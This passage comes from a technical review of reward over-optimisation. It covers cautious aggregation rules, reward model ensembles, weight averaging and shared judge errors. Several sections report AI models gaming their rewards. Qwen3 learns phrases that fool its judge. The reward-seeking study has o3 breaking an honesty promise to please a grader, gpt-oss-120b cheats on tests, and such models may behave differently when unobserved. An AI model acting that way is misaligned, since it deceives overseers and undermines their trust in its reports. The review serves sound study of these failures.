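The rules also differ in how much an unlikely hypothesis affects the choice. If the robot cannot ask, under the mean it stacks once the probability of keepsakes exceeds one in six. With the penalty of ½σ, the threshold is about one in twenty. Under the minimum, the probability makes no difference as long as the hypothesis is in the set.

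If we remove the keepsakes hypothesis and give the other two 50% each, throwing the papers away scores 10 under both, so its mean and minimum are 10 and its standard deviation is zero. Asking scores only 9, so under every rule the robot throws the papers away without asking. Having two hypotheses and a cautious rule gives no protection here, because neither hypothesis accounts for keepsakes.

### Caution about bad outcomes only

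A penalty on variance or standard deviation also lowers a plan's score for outcomes that are better than expected. Suppose a plan is worth 5 under the space hypothesis, 5 under tidiness and 50 under keepsakes. It is never worse than stacking the papers, but its mean of 9.5 minus half its standard deviation is only 2.75, so the rule would reject it.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use it in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, where the score of a policy is

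λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the bad outcomes count, to 1, where only the mean does. In the example, half of plan A's worst 20% comes from the keepsakes hypothesis, where it scores −20, and half from the other hypotheses, where it scores 10, so its CVaR is −5. With λ = ½, plan A scores 1 and plan B scores 5.

Brown and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated factory whose machines pass through four stages of ageing. Replacing parts is expensive, while leaving an old machine alone is cheap on average but occasionally ruinous. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from the assumed distributions of these costs. The policy with the highest average reward never repaired anything. The policy with λ = 0 sometimes repaired machines in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Policies between these two had a slightly lower average reward than the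 first, but much smaller worst losses.

The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while a mistake by the vacuum would do much less harm. A later paper, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends this approach to tasks with continuous movements. It notes that Bayesian methods often infer a whole distribution over rewards but then optimise only its mean or its most probable member.

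### Scores need a common scale and zero point

All of these rules compare numbers from different reward functions, and those numbers may not be comparable. If we add 30 points to every score under the keepsakes hypothesis, throwing the papers away scores 10, 10 and 10, and stacking them scores 5, 5 and 35. Stacking is still better by 25 points if the papers are keepsakes. But throwing them away now has the higher minimum, 10 to 5, and the higher mean minus half a standard deviation, 10 to 3.5. The difference between the two means doesn't change, because both rise by 3 points.

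This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fix their zero point. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that each model may have a different zero point for every prompt, so medians and minimums across models are meaningless. Suppose three models score one answer 0, 4 and 5, and another answer 1, 5 and 1. The medians are 4 and 1, so the first answer ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from both of the third model's scores doesn't change which answer that model prefers, but the medians become 0 and 1, so the second answer ranks higher.

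Eisenstein and colleagues set the zero point during training by adding a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Models trained to rate single answers, for example on factual accuracy, don't need this penalty.

The mean also depends on the unit of measurement. Doubling every original score under the keepsakes hypothesis changes the mean to 5 for throwing the papers away and 5.5 for stacking them, which reverses the choice. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) discuss this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, where the hypotheses are ethical theories. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second will dominate the average merely because its numbers are larger. The Bradley-Terry formula sets a unit, but that unit reflects how consistently people choose, and people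 may choose consistently between options that hardly matter to them.

One remedy is to standardise the scores. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a chatbot's candidate answers, takes each reward model's scores for one prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This puts the models on the same scale, but it magnifies trivial differences when a model scores all the candidates almost equally. Ecoffet and Lehman instead divide each theory's scores by their typical spread across all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has little influence on choices where it rates the options almost equally. They also tried giving the theories equal budgets of votes. In that system, a compromise that no theory ranks first can never win, however highly they all rate it.

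Cautious planning also needs a reference point, which partly determines what a robot does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one of two actions is defined as the zero point, a robot that plans for the worst case will choose it unless the other action is better under every hypothesis. If the zero point is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the zero point is the average features of its training routes, the robot tries to do something similar to what it did in training. This worked best of the several reference points they compared, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

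The regret version of Brown and colleagues' method scores each policy by how much better it does than a human demonstrator under each hypothesis. In one test, the demonstrator had walked only on white squares, and the penalty for red squares was unknown. The most cautious policy avoided red squares completely when policies were scored against the demonstrator. Without that comparison, the most cautious policy took a short cut through a red square, because white squares also carried a penalty under some hypotheses.

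### Training against the worst case

The set of hypotheses can also be infinite. Karwowski and colleagues consider every reward function within a certain angle θ of the proxy. They remove differences between reward functions that no policy can affect, then treat each function as a direction in space and measure the angle between directions. Reward functions at an angle of 0° rank all policies identically, and those at 180° rank them in opposite orders.

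Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the frequencies η(s, a) with which it takes action a in state s. Together, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises as long as its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face. The true reward may fall in this new direction, in which case over-optimisation begins at the turn.

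To see how common this is, the researchers built grid worlds and other small environments, each with a true reward and a series of proxies increasingly far from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

Their remedy is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin θ × the fastest possible gain.

If designers believe that the proxy is at most 30° from the true reward, they should stop training once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within 30° of the proxy would start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point is best for the worst case, provided that the proxy's rate of gain only decreases during training.

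They also derive a training objective that finds the best worst-case policy overall, instead of the best point on one path. It splits the policy's point η into a part along the proxy's direction and a part at right angles to it, and maximises

along − tan θ × across.

Movement in the proxy's direction counts in the policy's favour, but sideways movement counts against the policy because some reward function in the set would penalise it, and the penalty grows with θ.

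In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward, but the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% in randomly generated environments to 44% in a grid world with a cliff. Half of the runs in random environments lost almost nothing, while a quarter of the runs in the cliff world lost more than 71%. In some runs, stopping early increased the true reward. The losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

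The guarantee holds only if the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. The experimenters could calculate the angle because they had created both rewards, but the designer of a real system would have to estimate it. If the estimate is too small, the result can be as bad as with no precaution.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives almost the same formula from statistics. It considers every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy on the behaviour of an existing reference policy. It gives them all the same mean and standard deviation on that behaviour, so they share a zero point and unit. The worst-case objective is again the proxy's score minus a penalty for sideways movement away from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy's score is √(1 − r²)/r, which equals tan θ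 if r = cos θ. This weight is 0.48 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.73 at 0.5.

In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalised distance from the reference policy. But the correlation doesn't limit how low rewards can be in situations the reference policy never visits, so the method gives an agent no basis for trying anything completely new.

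### One formula for several rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like separate inventions. In 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three from one formula for chatbot training. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise its reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, so that it doesn't change too much. Hahami and colleagues replace the single reward with a distribution p over possible rewards for each answer, and imagine an adversary who may swap p for a more pessimistic distribution Q. The adversary wants the average reward to be low, but pays a cost of β times the divergence between Q and p. The best choice for the adversary is to multiply the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight towards low rewards. The answer's effective reward is then

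−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over p. When β is very large, changing the distribution costs the adversary too much, and the formula gives the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest reward, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a bell curve, it gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Throwing away the papers has a mean of 7 and a variance of 81, so we can compare its effective reward with the bell-curve version.

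| β | Effective reward of plan A | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | −0.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | −17.7 | −33.5 |

Stacking the papers is worth 5 at any β, and becomes the better plan once β falls below about 27. At β = 10, the bell-curve version is too optimistic because it ignores how lopsided the distribution is, with a small chance of a very bad result. At β = 1, its value is below −20, the worst score under any hypothesis, so no weighting of the three hypotheses could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve version as the default for small ensembles, since five or ten reward models are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution.

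The derivation clarifies what each rule assumes, but does not prove that caution is right. Hahami and colleagues also start from a different assumption, that an answer with reward r counts as good with a probability proportional to e^(r/β). Averaging over the uncertainty then gives β log E[e^(r/β)], which is higher than the mean. At β = 10, throwing away the papers would be worth 9.0 instead of 7. They choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking.

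The size of the penalty is also partly a choice. In the derivation, β limits both how far the chatbot can depart from the original model and how much power the adversary has. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these limits could be separate numbers and that they use one for simplicity. The variance must also reflect the reward model's actual uncertainty. Ordinary training can distort it, because single labels don't show how closely people were divided.

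### The price of caution

A cautious system gives up good outcomes as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, since neither appeared in training. The robot planned especially conservatively, judging each step of a route by the reward function that made that step look worst, instead of using a single worst reward function for the whole route. Different steps could therefore be judged by different hypotheses. This worked much better in the tests, probably because the robot had only a limited sample of hypotheses, and few of them penalised every dangerous kind of terrain.

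The range of hypotheses a system considers matters as much as the rule it uses to choose a plan. If the range is so wide that every plan is disastrous under at least one hypothesis, a worst-case rule offers no guidance and can stop the system from doing anything useful. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the width adjustable. Its hypotheses are complete models of the world that predict both the agent's observations and its rewards. The agent ranks the models by probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. With a threshold of 85%, the robot in the study would keep only the space and tidiness hypotheses and throw the papers away. With a threshold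 of 95%, it would also keep the keepsakes hypothesis and stack the papers.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a high enough share, the agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even one its designers could not describe in advance. The proof assumes that the true model of the world is among the hypotheses, and the agent would need far too much computation to build. They also cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

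Because such an agent avoids anything new, it would learn very little on its own. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. The agent lets the mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, and also whenever that worst case is zero, the lowest possible value. The agent learns from what the mentor does and needs the mentor less over time, and its performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

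Karwowski and colleagues outline a similar way to reduce the reward lost by stopping early. When further training would start to lower some plausible reward, the system requests better information about the true reward, narrows the angle θ and continues. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if each answer gives a correct bound on the angle and the bounds shrink towards zero.

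## Do ensembles of reward models stop over-optimisation?

If five reward models have different faults, an answer that exploits a fault in one will probably get an ordinary score from the other four. Conservative aggregation, meaning any rule that lowers an answer's score when the models disagree, should remove most of the reward for exploiting the fault. Two experiments tested this in practice in 2023. Ensembles could eliminate over-optimisation in one, but only reduced it in the other.

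### An ensemble tested against a simulated judge

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles in place of single proxies. The gold model, whose scores again counted as the truth, had 7 billion parameters. A language model generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed a random 25% of these labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training data. Most of the tests used proxies with 44 million parameters.

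The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. They first applied these rules to best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 12,500. When the labels were correct, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75% (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The gold score never fell as n grew with the two conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, but it fell with the mean if the labels contained errors.

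One very high score can raise the mean even if the other four models score the answer correctly. The minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the faulty labels, the variance among the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold if they trained the policy on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards answers that the proxies scored less consistently, as we would expect if it was exploiting the errors of individual members.

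The conservative rules were less effective in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Over 3,000 training steps, they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Preventing it completely also required a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. With a conservative rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was considerably lower. An ensemble therefore allowed the policy to change more before its reward became misleading.

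Ensembles with four or five members worked about equally well, while those with three were noticeably worse. The ensembles still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy's 1.4 billion, and when the researchers varied the amount of training data.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues made their reward models differ more. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The five runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used real human preferences, one about summaries of Reddit posts and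 the other about a chatbot's helpfulness. The third task was to write summaries that agree with their source, and its reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models of each kind were almost equally accurate on new examples from the same data. The largest summary models, for example, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. This is the same underspecification that affected the CoinRun agent. Disagreement between the models also grew as the policy trained.

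When one reward model ranked an answer first, models from other pretraining runs scored that answer much lower than models from the same run did. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore share some of its mistakes, so their scores are less independent than those of models pretrained separately.

The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs (pretrain ensembles) with ensembles of five from a single pretraining run (fine-tune ensembles). They measured quality by how often a larger reward model scored an output above the starting model's. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, using the largest reward models they compared and averaging scores within each ensemble, this win rate was 90% for the pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. Averaging was usually the best way to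 combine scores or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

With reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the reward used for training was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models, less often but still in many cases with fine-tune ensembles, and least often with pretrain ensembles, where it happened only at the smallest size. Pretrain ensembles take the most compute because each member is pretrained separately.

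### The faults that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the text that the trained policies produced. They found five dramatic changes, none of which the ensembles prevented.

The chatbot had started to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, the share of lists in the chatbot's answers reached about 50%. It reached about the same level for policies trained on three of the five members alone.

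Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did a measure of how much text they copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training exaggerated both far beyond anything in the data. When the goal was to agree with the source, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Saying less is an easy way to avoid contradicting a document, and every member of the ensemble rewarded it.

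A conservative rule cannot penalise these changes, because it reacts only to disagreement. If all five models overrate a list, their minimum is also too high and their variance may be small. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The main difference was probably in the preference labels. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results, so any flaw in that model counted as correct. The errors they added to the labels were random. Human preferences also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on them can learn to exaggerate these tendencies in the same way. An ensemble handles random errors much better than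 these shared ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues, but the choice of ensemble members can't explain why. Coste and colleagues used only fine-tune ensembles, which did worse than pretrain ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. Eisenstein and colleagues found lasting faults even in their best ensembles, which were more diverse than those Coste and colleagues used.

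The two groups also judged success differently. Coste and colleagues mainly tracked the gold score during training. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges and also looked for specific changes in the outputs. The first judge was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it might have made the same mistakes. The second, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on that data, and it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first did. Both judges were language models, so a person reading the summaries might have objected to something neither penalised.

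The amount of optimisation was different too, but the comparison doesn't favour either study overall. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-n sampling, the standard estimate of the KL divergence from the initial policy is about 8.4 nats with the 12,500 samples that Coste and colleagues used, and about 3.2 with the 64 that Eisenstein and colleagues used at most. The more optimistic study, by Coste and colleagues, therefore optimised much harder against its ensembles in this test. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues measured the gold score along runs of a fixed length. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, which gave the policies more opportunity to find faults in the reward.

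The results are compatible if ensembles mostly correct errors that differ between their members. Neither experiment collected new comparisons as the policy changed, although Christiano and colleagues had done so in 2017. Coste and colleagues mention this as an open question, along with whether their results hold for larger models.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation and memory as running one, so researchers soon looked for ways to reduce both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three small output heads. The proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. Policies trained with the two designs reached similar gold scores, and both did better than policies trained on a single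 reward.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) combined several reward models into one by averaging their weights, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. It fine-tuned each model from the same pretrained language model, with a different data order and slightly different settings. The averaged network takes no more computation to run than any of the originals.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't usually produce a useful network. It works here because models that share their pretraining stay similar enough that mixing their weights gives a model about as accurate as the originals, or better. The method therefore cannot combine models from different pretraining runs, although such models formed the strongest ensembles in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues.

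Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues calculate how averaging networks' weights differs from averaging their scores. Suppose that each fine-tuning run has a probability p of learning to use some feature of an answer. With many runs, the feature's influence is proportional to p if the scores are averaged, and to p² if the weights are averaged. Under weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its full influence, while one that 20% of runs learn keeps only 4%. This suppresses accidental patterns that only a few runs picked up, such as those that help a model memorise wrong labels. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged network memorised fewer of the errors than an ordinary ensemble did.

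The formula also implies that averaging doesn't reduce the influence of a feature that every run learns. If every run learns to reward length, for example, p and p² are both 1. The shared fault therefore becomes more influential relative to features that only some runs learn.

In the main experiment, a policy trained with the averaged reward model to summarise Reddit posts won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model. A large language model, rather than people, supplied the preference labels and also judged these comparisons. Over-optimisation still occurred eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed it but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. An ordinary ensemble did worse than weight averaging with the same number of members, but the researchers only had the resources to test ensembles of two members,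 and Coste and colleagues had found that four or five work best.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google has used weight-averaged reward models outside experiments, as part of the training for its Gemma 3 chat models. Google also rewarded the chat models for code that ran properly and for correct solutions to maths problems, so we can't tell from Gemma 3's performance how much the averaging contributed.

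### Judges from different model families

The reward models in these experiments came from the same pretrained model or from pretraining runs that differed only by chance. Models from different companies might share fewer faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such a group on school maths problems, whose answers can be checked without a gold model.

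They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the reward. At first the model was its own judge, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made a "Yes" more probable even when the solution was wrong.

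The researchers then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral that did not change during training. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had again learned empty reasoning patterns that most of the judges accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which is partly conservative because one firm objection lowers the reward considerably. If three judges give a solution a 99% probability of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 31%. Averaging logarithms didn't help when the judges accepted the same bad arguments. The experiment didn't test taking the minimum or penalising variance, and one of the four judges was the model in training, so it doesn't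 show how well four independent judges with a stricter rule would do.

Giving the judge correct answers worked better than adding judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given the correct answers to 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when it was given 1%. As in CoinRun, a little evidence that distinguished the proxy from the true goal had a large effect. Maths problems have correct answers that a computer can look up, but such answers are rarely available for questions about what people want.

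Adding reward models to an ensemble helps more when their errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with a suitably good ensemble of n reward models, the true reward approaches the best achievable level at a rate of 1/√n. At that rate, quadrupling the number of models would halve the remaining gap. But models fine-tuned from the same base model may learn the same flawed preferences, and then the ensemble cannot eliminate reward hacking.

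### Training that gives less weight to uncertain rewards

Two methods from 2026 use uncertainty to change how much a policy learns from each reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies this idea to a common training method in which the policy, a chatbot, writes several answers to one prompt. This training method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The policy then becomes more likely to produce answers with positive results and less likely to produce those with negative ones.

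One unreliable score can distort the training signal for a whole group of answers. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip and the chatbot writes four answers. A short, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 because the reward model overrates it. The average is 9, so relative to the group the useful answer gets −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. The policy therefore learns to write more answers like the long one.

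To prevent this, the reward model predicts a range for each score, and the method uses the width of the range to estimate the variance of the error, N. It also estimates S, the variance due to real differences in quality within the group. It then multiplies each answer's effect on training by

S / (S + N).

If S is 4, an answer with an error variance of 1 keeps 80% of its effect, while one with an error variance of 36 keeps only 10%.

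The paper's abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments tested only the reward model. On three preference datasets, the researchers compared the model's predictions with the true ratings for the half of the examples where it was most confident. It explained 0.54, 0.79 and 0.99 of the variation in those ratings, compared with 0.40, 0.63 and 0.88 for an ordinary ensemble. These results show that the model's confidence was a better guide to which of its predictions were accurate. They don't show that a policy trained with it would stop exploiting its errors, a question the researchers mostly left to future work. The researchers also note that the uncertainty estimates may become less reliable if the policy's answers move far from the training data, as they usually do during over-optimisation.

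In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained policies, though not language models. The method gives a reward less weight when several networks disagree about an action's long-term value, or when human ratings of the action vary. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with other methods. Three simulated annotators provided the ratings, and safety violations stayed close to zero even when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to those ratings.

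This method assumes that large errors in the reward occur only where the networks or the annotators disagree. The chatbot's lists are a counterexample, because all the reward models scored them highly. The 93.6% reduction is good evidence that discounting works in simulated tasks where mistakes come with disagreement, but it doesn't show that discounting would work against faults that language-model judges share.

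### A policy that learns to please its grader

All of these methods try to improve the reward, but a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did. A language model may learn to do whatever its grader rewards, whether the grader is a single reward model, an ensemble or a set of automatic tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want.

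The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these two goals by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. If the copies then behaved differently, the researchers could tell whether the model was following the grader or the leadership. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test.

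They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences about programming style more than earlier ones did, although the strength of this trend varied between tests.

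The researchers also studied gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, after training had taught it to cheat on tests to earn reward. Fine-tuning on the contrasting documents changed this model's behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

More varied training examples, which helped in CoinRun, may not solve this problem. A model that correctly predicts what its grader wants will earn a high reward on any new example, so training cannot penalise it for having the wrong goal.

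Højmark and colleagues did not test ensembles of reward models. A more accurate ensemble would give a policy fewer chances to earn reward for behaviour that people don't want, but a policy that learned to aim for the ensemble's approval would still score well. The researchers warn that such a policy may behave differently when no grader is present, because the approval it learned to aim for is then undefined.

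## Why do the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes?

A shared error is a mistake that all members of an ensemble make in the same direction. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found that every reward model trained to reward agreement with the source gave short summaries higher scores. Adding more members doesn't remove a shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training a policy against it leads to the policy that is best for the members' average reward, which still contains the bias.

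### Where shared errors come from

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, made by the same annotators. If those annotators tended to prefer confident answers, correct or not, every model will probably learn to prefer them too. Training each model on a different random half of the comparisons doesn't help, because every half contains the same tendency.

Sometimes the annotator is a language model. *RoPoLL* (2026), a method for combining the scores of several language models, reports an average correlation of 0.71 between pairs of models on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. On two datasets that people labelled, the correlation was 0.49. Sharing an annotator may explain the difference, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. The answers in a dataset can also have an influence. Many public preference datasets contain many answers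 from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models trained on them may reward a familiar style instead of quality.

A reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's leanings after training on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than models built on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama models more strongly favoured words about individual goals, such as "success".

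The researchers then trained Gemma and Llama reward models with identical settings on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between them narrowed early in training but never closed. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference, but models built on Qwen still differed from both. If all the members of an ensemble start from Gemma, they may share its leaning and show no disagreement about it. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their models separately, but on different samples of the same collection of text, so the models could still learn the same leanings.

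Models trained separately also tend to learn the same easy rules. A reward model may learn to score answers by their length or by whether they contain a list, instead of by whether they are useful, much as the CoinRun agent learned to "go right". Ensembles helped relatively little with summaries that had to agree with their source, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because the members shared a shortcut of this kind, rewarding shorter summaries.

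Small shared biases can become large errors when a policy moves far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty there, because all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five reward models are trained on answers of around 100 words, and their scores rise by 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each extra 100 words. For an answer of 1,000 words, they predict gains of 8.1 to 9.9 points over a 100-word answer. If people would find the longer answer 2 points worse, the average prediction is 11 points too high. The standard deviation of the five predictions is only about 0.6, so subtracting half of it from the average would correct just 0.3 points of the error.

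### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

Let a judge be any model that scores answers, and let its error be the score it gives minus the answer's true quality. Suppose an ensemble has J judges, each judge's error has a variance of s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. In this case there are J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of rs², and taking the average divides the total by J²:

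Var(average error) = (Js² + J(J − 1)rs²) / J² = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, the first term approaches zero, but the second approaches rs². Independent judges would have a variance of s² divided by their number, so the ensemble is as good as

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent judges. With r = 0.5, four judges count as 4/2.5 = 1.6, and no number of judges counts as more than 1/r = 2.

| Correlation r | 4 judges count as | 9 judges count as | Upper limit |
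|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten answers from one household tell a researcher less than ten answers from strangers.

### Why agreement can hide an error

Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u, which are independent of each other. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the mean score. With J judges,

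Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared part of the error is missing from the second formula because it raises or lowers every member's score equally. Disagreement among the members therefore measures only the errors that averaging cancels.

For example, suppose a panel of four judges has no shared error and Var(u) = 4. Its expected disagreement is 3, and the variance of its average error is 1. Another panel of four has Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.4. Its expected disagreement is 0.3, and the variance of its average error is 4.1. The judges on the second panel agree much more closely, but their average is much less reliable.

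Nor can any other statistic calculated from the scores reveal the shared part, as Afrin and Shihab prove in a few lines. Apart from a fixed offset for each judge and prompt, judge j's score is q + eⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Choose any amount h that varies between answers and averages zero over them. Then add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

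(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ.

Every score stays the same, although the shared error has changed by h. Suppose half of a chatbot's candidate answers are lists, and let h be −3 for lists and +3 for ordinary prose. The same scores then fit both a world in which the judges score lists and prose correctly and a world in which every judge overrates lists by 3 points and underrates prose by 3. Only outside information about quality, or an assumption about how the errors arise, can distinguish these two worlds. Requiring h to average zero excludes errors that add the same amount to every answer, which wouldn't affect the choice between answers.

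### How much a search can exploit

Shared errors matter more when a system searches for high scores. Suppose it generates K candidate answers and picks the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

b + √(2v log K),

where b is any offset common to all answers to the prompt, and v is a limit on the spread of the average error. The chosen answer's true quality is, on average, at most 2√(2v log K) below that of the best candidate.

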